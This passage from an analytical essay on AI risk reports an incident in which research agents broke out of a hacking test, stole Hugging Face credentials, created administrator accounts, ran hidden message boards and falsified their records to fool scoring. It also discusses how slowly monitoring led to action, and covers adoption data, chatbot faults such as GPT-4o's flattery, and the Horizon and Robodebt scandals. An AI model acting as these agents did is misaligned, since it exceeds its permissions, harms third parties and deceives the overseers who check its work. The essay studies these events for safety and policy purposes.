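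These delays measure the time until publication, which can be much longer than the time until detection. A company may find a problem within a day and spend months investigating it before telling anyone, and the Medicare incident was already known in August. But late publication gives other organisations less time to protect themselves, even if the company concerned reacted quickly.

The Hugging Face breach became public much sooner than the others. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems and published what it knew without waiting to learn who was responsible. Its announcement was incomplete, but it gave other companies a description of the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

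### How quickly OpenAI shut things down

OpenAI suspended some tests after the outage of 4 July but resumed hacking tests on 7 July. It responded much more thoroughly to the second discovery. On 20 July, it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut off the research environment's access to the package server. Responders had to disable 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages and delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

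Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that it had missed. The shutdown took nine days, even though the models were meant only for internal research and ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Withdrawing a model that thousands of customers had built into their products would be much harder, and recalling every copy of an open-weight model would be impossible.

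OpenAI then set faster response targets. Its monitoring systems are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

On 19 July, a response within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, before agents gained access to the 956 secrets at 14:43. On 11 July, a one-hour response would have been too slow to keep Hugging Face's credentials off the message board, because the agents posted them there in 26 minutes. It would still have prevented almost everything that followed.

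OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June, staff received a correct warning, identified the agents' message board and let the test continue.

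Stopping the run was also the slow step in the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe. Another incident followed on 20 September, despite two months of stronger safeguards. This time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within days.

### Two readings of the breach

The same events can support either a fairly calm view or an alarmed one. *SANS Internet Storm Center's When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the Hugging Face breach as one of the year's more instructive incidents for defenders. noze argues that its most solid lesson is about ordinary security rather than AI. The agents did find previously unknown flaws, but they got much further because of ordinary mistakes, such as an internal account with far more power than it needed. Companies have known for years how to prevent such mistakes.

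OpenAI's later experiments also support the calmer view. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software setup that customers get, they were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. If these preliminary results hold up, customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way than those in the test.

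The agents were also poor at hiding. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scoring, not people. The continuity hypothesis predicts visible, limited failures like these.

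One of the METR investigators was much more worried. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack, in its subtitle, a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the most important fact is how late people discovered the attack. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July, but the company learned of its agents' attack only a week after it was over. If later agents are faster or better at concealing what they do, an equally late response would let them do far more damage.

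Both readings fit the known facts, because one is mainly about the harm and the other about the response. The small harm is not strong evidence that future harm will be small, since it depended partly on the goals the agents happened to have and on an unexplained interruption. The slow response is only one case, and the company has since changed its procedures. But the causes of the delay were not unusual. The warnings did not look serious, something was often going wrong in the system, and people wanted to continue their work.

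The time between the first internal warning and the first effective intervention would be the most useful figure from future incidents for the dispute about speed. At OpenAI, it was about 40 days for the original message board, from 26 May to 5 July. If companies cut this time to an hour and keep it there as agents improve, the calmer view will look much stronger. A fall in the number of reported incidents would be less informative, because companies can choose what to report.

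### What the record leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from companies that chose to publish it. OpenAI invited the METR investigators, decided which period they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

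The evidence on even this closely studied breach is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had data on a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Their automatic search for falsified records missed some examples, including one by the agent that had founded the board. A simple search of Hugging Face's own logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest.

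Incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave, because companies rarely say how many runs went well. AISI's 122 runs on the live internet are an exception, and agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of them. Those agents were doing security work, so the rate may be far too high for agents that book travel or write reports. The tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July do not provide a better estimate, because they were not independent, and hundreds of them could read about a way to cheat once one agent had found it.

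The known cases also cannot show how much worse agents might behave in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants a full investigation to answer, along with whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and proposes releasing narrower findings first. In July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after the first intervention and faced a much larger attack by the end of the week, which is a reason not to restart the affected models during the investigation.

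## Adoption figures and harms that spread through products and institutions

Adoption made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, but it matters much more for faults in products and for institutions that gradually come to depend on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to change over decades, a prediction that can now be partly tested against two years of survey data. The results depend on whether one measures how many people use AI or how much of their work they do with it.

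### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, according to Samaa TV, and 900 million by late February 2026, according to CTV News. Sacra, an investor-research site, reports that an OpenAI manager put the number at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026. These are OpenAI's own figures, and someone who asks one question a week counts as a user.

American businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the results and is published by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. The Census Bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) likewise puts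 the share between 17 and 20 percent from December to May.

Nothing in the series looks like a sudden jump, and firms predicted the rise well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that firms surveyed between November and January expected the share to reach 22 percent within six months, and it reached almost exactly that level.

The series has two breaks. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which gave much lower figures. In October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results after that change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new wording had little visible effect.

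Other surveys give far higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three of them for the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted some kind of AI.

These figures can all be roughly right, because most American firms are tiny but most workers work for larger ones. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. In Willison's averages for the surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of these large firms use AI, compared with between 21 and 23 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees.

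FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives another high figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September. The figure appears to come from Ramp, which supplies payment cards to businesses and whose customers may not be typical.

### How much of the work AI does

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The same economists have continued the survey. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6 percent of adults used generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) now puts the share at 45 percent for August 2024 and 62 percent for May 2026.

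The share of work hours in which people use AI has also risen, but it is still small. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers used AI for 4.1 percent of work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The 2024 figure is above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, so that range and these figures are not directly comparable. The time workers thought they had saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of work hours. In a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is 53 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI.

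The table shows how long each measure would take to double if it kept growing at its recent rate.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 500 million (March 2025) | 1.2 billion (November 2026) | 15 months |
| US firms using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 21 months |
| Large companies scaling AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | 21 months |
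| US workers using generative AI in the past week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) | 44 months |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% (Q3 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) | 34 months |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% (Q3 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) | 46 months |

Several estimates show the time horizon of the best models recently doubling about every four months, so use at work is growing many times more slowly than this measure of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts. The comparison is loose because a percentage, unlike a time horizon, cannot keep doubling, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

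Even people who use AI at work mostly use it for a few things. The economists who run the survey call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. The Census paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help with existing tasks.

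AI's reported effect on company profits has also changed little. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people around the world. Eighty percent thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier.

Although average adoption is low, it is very high in some occupations. In the St. Louis Fed data, 85 percent of information security analysts, 82 percent of network and computer systems administrators, and around 80 percent of chief executives use AI. A mistake in an administrator's work can do more damage than a mistake in a thousand marketing emails, because administrators can delete a company's data or open its network to strangers.

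### Consequential work and agents with broad permissions

People seem to use AI less where mistakes have serious consequences. Common predictions based on what AI can do put use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants at 61 percent, but only 16.8 percent use it. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor expected obstacles of this kind to slow AI down in high-stakes work.

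Small businesses may be less careful. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Among those using AI, the share who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026, and about 74 percent had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The owners had all chosen to take a business course, so they may be keener on new tools than most. Only 18 percent used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

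Agents are spreading mainly through large companies. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue who said they were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 percent of all the survey's respondents were scaling up agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. Factories are therefore fairly well protected from agent failures for now, but agents in an IT department may have access to the systems that everyone else depends on.

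None of these surveys covered what the agents were allowed to do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied this through 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse information, whereas "action" tools let it change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27 to 65 percent of tool use. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

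Most of the action tools support work of medium importance, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein measured use by counting downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents took these actions, and they leave out private tools that companies build for themselves.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's models. About 80 percent came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample that covers a small part of one company's traffic.

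The same research suggests that people relax their control as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so they were still paying attention. But interrupting works only if the person notices a problem in time. People were also less involved in complex work, taking some part in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones.

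Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations grant more authority only after a system has proved reliable. The Claude Code data fit that, but the trust built up over months of use, not decades. The data end in early 2026, cover one provider and were classified by Claude itself. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how many agents across the economy have broad permissions.

### Faults in products that people already use

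People already use an established product when a fault appears in it, so someone who waited two years before trying ChatGPT gets a faulty update at the same time as everyone else.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI later said that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influences that limited flattery.

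The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Nobody knows how many of them it harmed. A similar fault that harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people in a product of that size and 12,000 in one with 1.2 billion users.

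CrowdStrike could have limited its faulty update by sending it to a few customers first. That precaution did not work for OpenAI, which tried the new GPT-4o on a small share of users and found that they liked it. Flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than a crash, because a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may look like an improvement. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model.

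Grok's antisemitic posts on X began on 8 July 2025. Its developer, xAI, traced them to a change late the previous evening that had restored old instructions, including one not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI reversed it. Two months earlier, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised that a team would monitor its answers around the clock.

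The third case took longer to stop, even though it happened in public. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted, and many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or nearly 200 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced on 14 January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes. Journalists could still get Grok to produce such images weeks later.

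| Case | Start | Main response | Time between them | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Rollback finished about 29 April | 5 days | A product with about 500 million weekly users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Late on 7 July 2025 | Change reversed on 8 July | 16 hours | Public posts on X |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | About 3 million images in 11 days |

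The two Grok cases involved the same developer and the same social network, but the image abuse lasted more than 20 times as long as the antisemitic posts. The posts came from a change that xAI had not meant to make, so it lost nothing by reversing it. The image editor was a new feature that many people were using, and xAI had to restrict it to stop the abuse. Slow detection does not explain the difference, since victims and journalists were complaining about the images within days.

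The cases also differ in how easily the harm can be undone. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in a day, but nobody can recall an image that strangers have saved. A product can also be hard to withdraw once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

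All three faults were in chatbots, which mostly produce text and images. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a flaw in one would reach every agent built on it. For example, an update that made a model slightly too likely to delete files could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same afternoon, including companies that had spent a year testing the previous version.

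### Three public systems that stayed wrong for years

Chatbot companies fixed faults in their products within weeks, partly because millions of people could see the problems. Three government-run systems did serious harm for much longer. None used modern AI, but each shows what can happen when an institution trusts an automated system more than the people it affects.

The UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Branch managers had to cover these shortfalls with their own money, and courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office had brought. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000, and the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven managers in 2009. The Post Office defended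 Horizon until December 2019. That month, it settled a lawsuit by Bates and 554 others, and a High Court judge ruled that the software had contained serious bugs.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. From the yearly total of A$26,000, the system calculated earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work, and demanded some of the benefits back.

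Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income had no legal basis, before a trial of the scheme began in July 2015. The scheme went national in 2016, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The government stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people.

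In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Under its reading of the law, a minor error could cost a family the entire benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority chose which claims to check using a self-learning model in which not having Dutch nationality counted as a risk factor. A lawyer there warned her superiors in March 2017 that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised its conduct that August. Ministers began to apologise in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

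| System | Start | Early warning | Official acknowledgement | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 2000, from branch managers | December 2019 | First settlement in 2019, a law overturning convictions in May 2024, payments still continuing in 2025 |
| Robodebt | Trial in July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | Refunds from July 2020, further settlement in 2025 |
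| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk model from 2013 | March 2017, from an internal lawyer | 2019 | Payments from 2020, still continuing in 2025 |

Official acknowledgement came about 19 years after an early warning for Horizon, five for Robodebt and two for the Dutch scandal. Redress took longer, and some of the damage was permanent. People had gone to prison, lost their homes or killed themselves, and Dutch authorities had taken more than a thousand children of affected parents into care.

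### Why correction took so long

The victims were scattered, and each knew only about their own case. Branch managers who rang the Horizon helpline recall staff telling them that nobody else was having problems. A person who received a Robodebt letter could not see that hundreds of thousands of other people had received one too. Many of the people affected were poor, and agreeing to a repayment plan was easier than challenging a government department.

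Nobody could tell from a single case whether the software was at fault. A shortfall in a branch's accounts might come from theft, a mistake at the counter or a bug, and the Post Office controlled the records that could have settled the question. All three institutions also expected individuals to prove their innocence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Australians had to find payslips that were several years old.

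The institutions also had reasons to defend their systems. The Australian government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. When people won challenges to their debts at a tribunal, the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so the rulings stayed unpublished and few others heard of them. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court supported the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019. Post Office executives had told Parliament and the press for years that Horizon was reliable.

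Any of these failures would have been easy to contain once someone in charge had decided to. Nobody had to act faster than the software, as defenders did with Slammer. The Australian government could have stopped sending letters on any day after 2015. Detection took up almost the whole length of all three failures because nobody in charge stepped in after the early warnings.

These three cases weaken the view that slow harm is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis held in all of them, since small incidents revealed the trouble long before it reached its full size. The institutions had years to respond but spent them arguing that nothing was wrong. Robodebt also shows that a failure can be slow to correct and still produce harm quickly. Correcting it took years, but it produced as many cases in a week as the old process had in a year, far more than the tribunals could examine.

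The three scandals show that courts, ombudsmen and journalists can take years to stop a harmful system, even in a wealthy democracy. They don't show how often this happens. Institutions may correct most of their faulty systems within months, and those cases rarely lead to public inquiries. Other faulty systems may still be undiscovered.

AI could shorten or lengthen such delays. Software could search thousands of complaints for a common cause, which no individual victim of Horizon could do. But simple arithmetic was enough to show the error in Robodebt, and a language model's reasons for rejecting a claim would be much harder to check. Dependence on a faulty system could also make its failures harder to correct. The Post Office was still running Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the High Court judgment, because its attempts to replace the system had failed. Accounts of gradual disempowerment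 assume that many institutions will become this dependent on AI at once.

### How soon attackers get the best capabilities

The extent of AI adoption does not limit deliberate misuse. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards only has to wait until someone publishes an open-weight model that is good enough. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general ability tests. In AISI's July comparison, two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks.

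AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models are four months behind the best closed models, the closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. If they are seven months behind, the closed models can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If progress speeds up and the lag in months stays the same, this gap in task length will grow, but the open-weight models that attackers use will also improve faster.

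The lag starts when a company releases a closed model. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so defenders who get early access have longer to prepare. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor consider early-access programmes important but insufficient. They add that a single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could undermine any policy that relied on keeping them scarce.

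An open-weight model that matches a closed model's test score may still be less useful in a real attack, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. But some attackers do not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The group that Anthropic linked to China carried out its espionage with Claude Code, a closed product with safeguards.

The developer of a closed model also keeps some control after release, since it can ban accounts or withdraw the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. If someone discovers months after release that the model can help attack hospitals, the publisher can warn the hospitals and release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.
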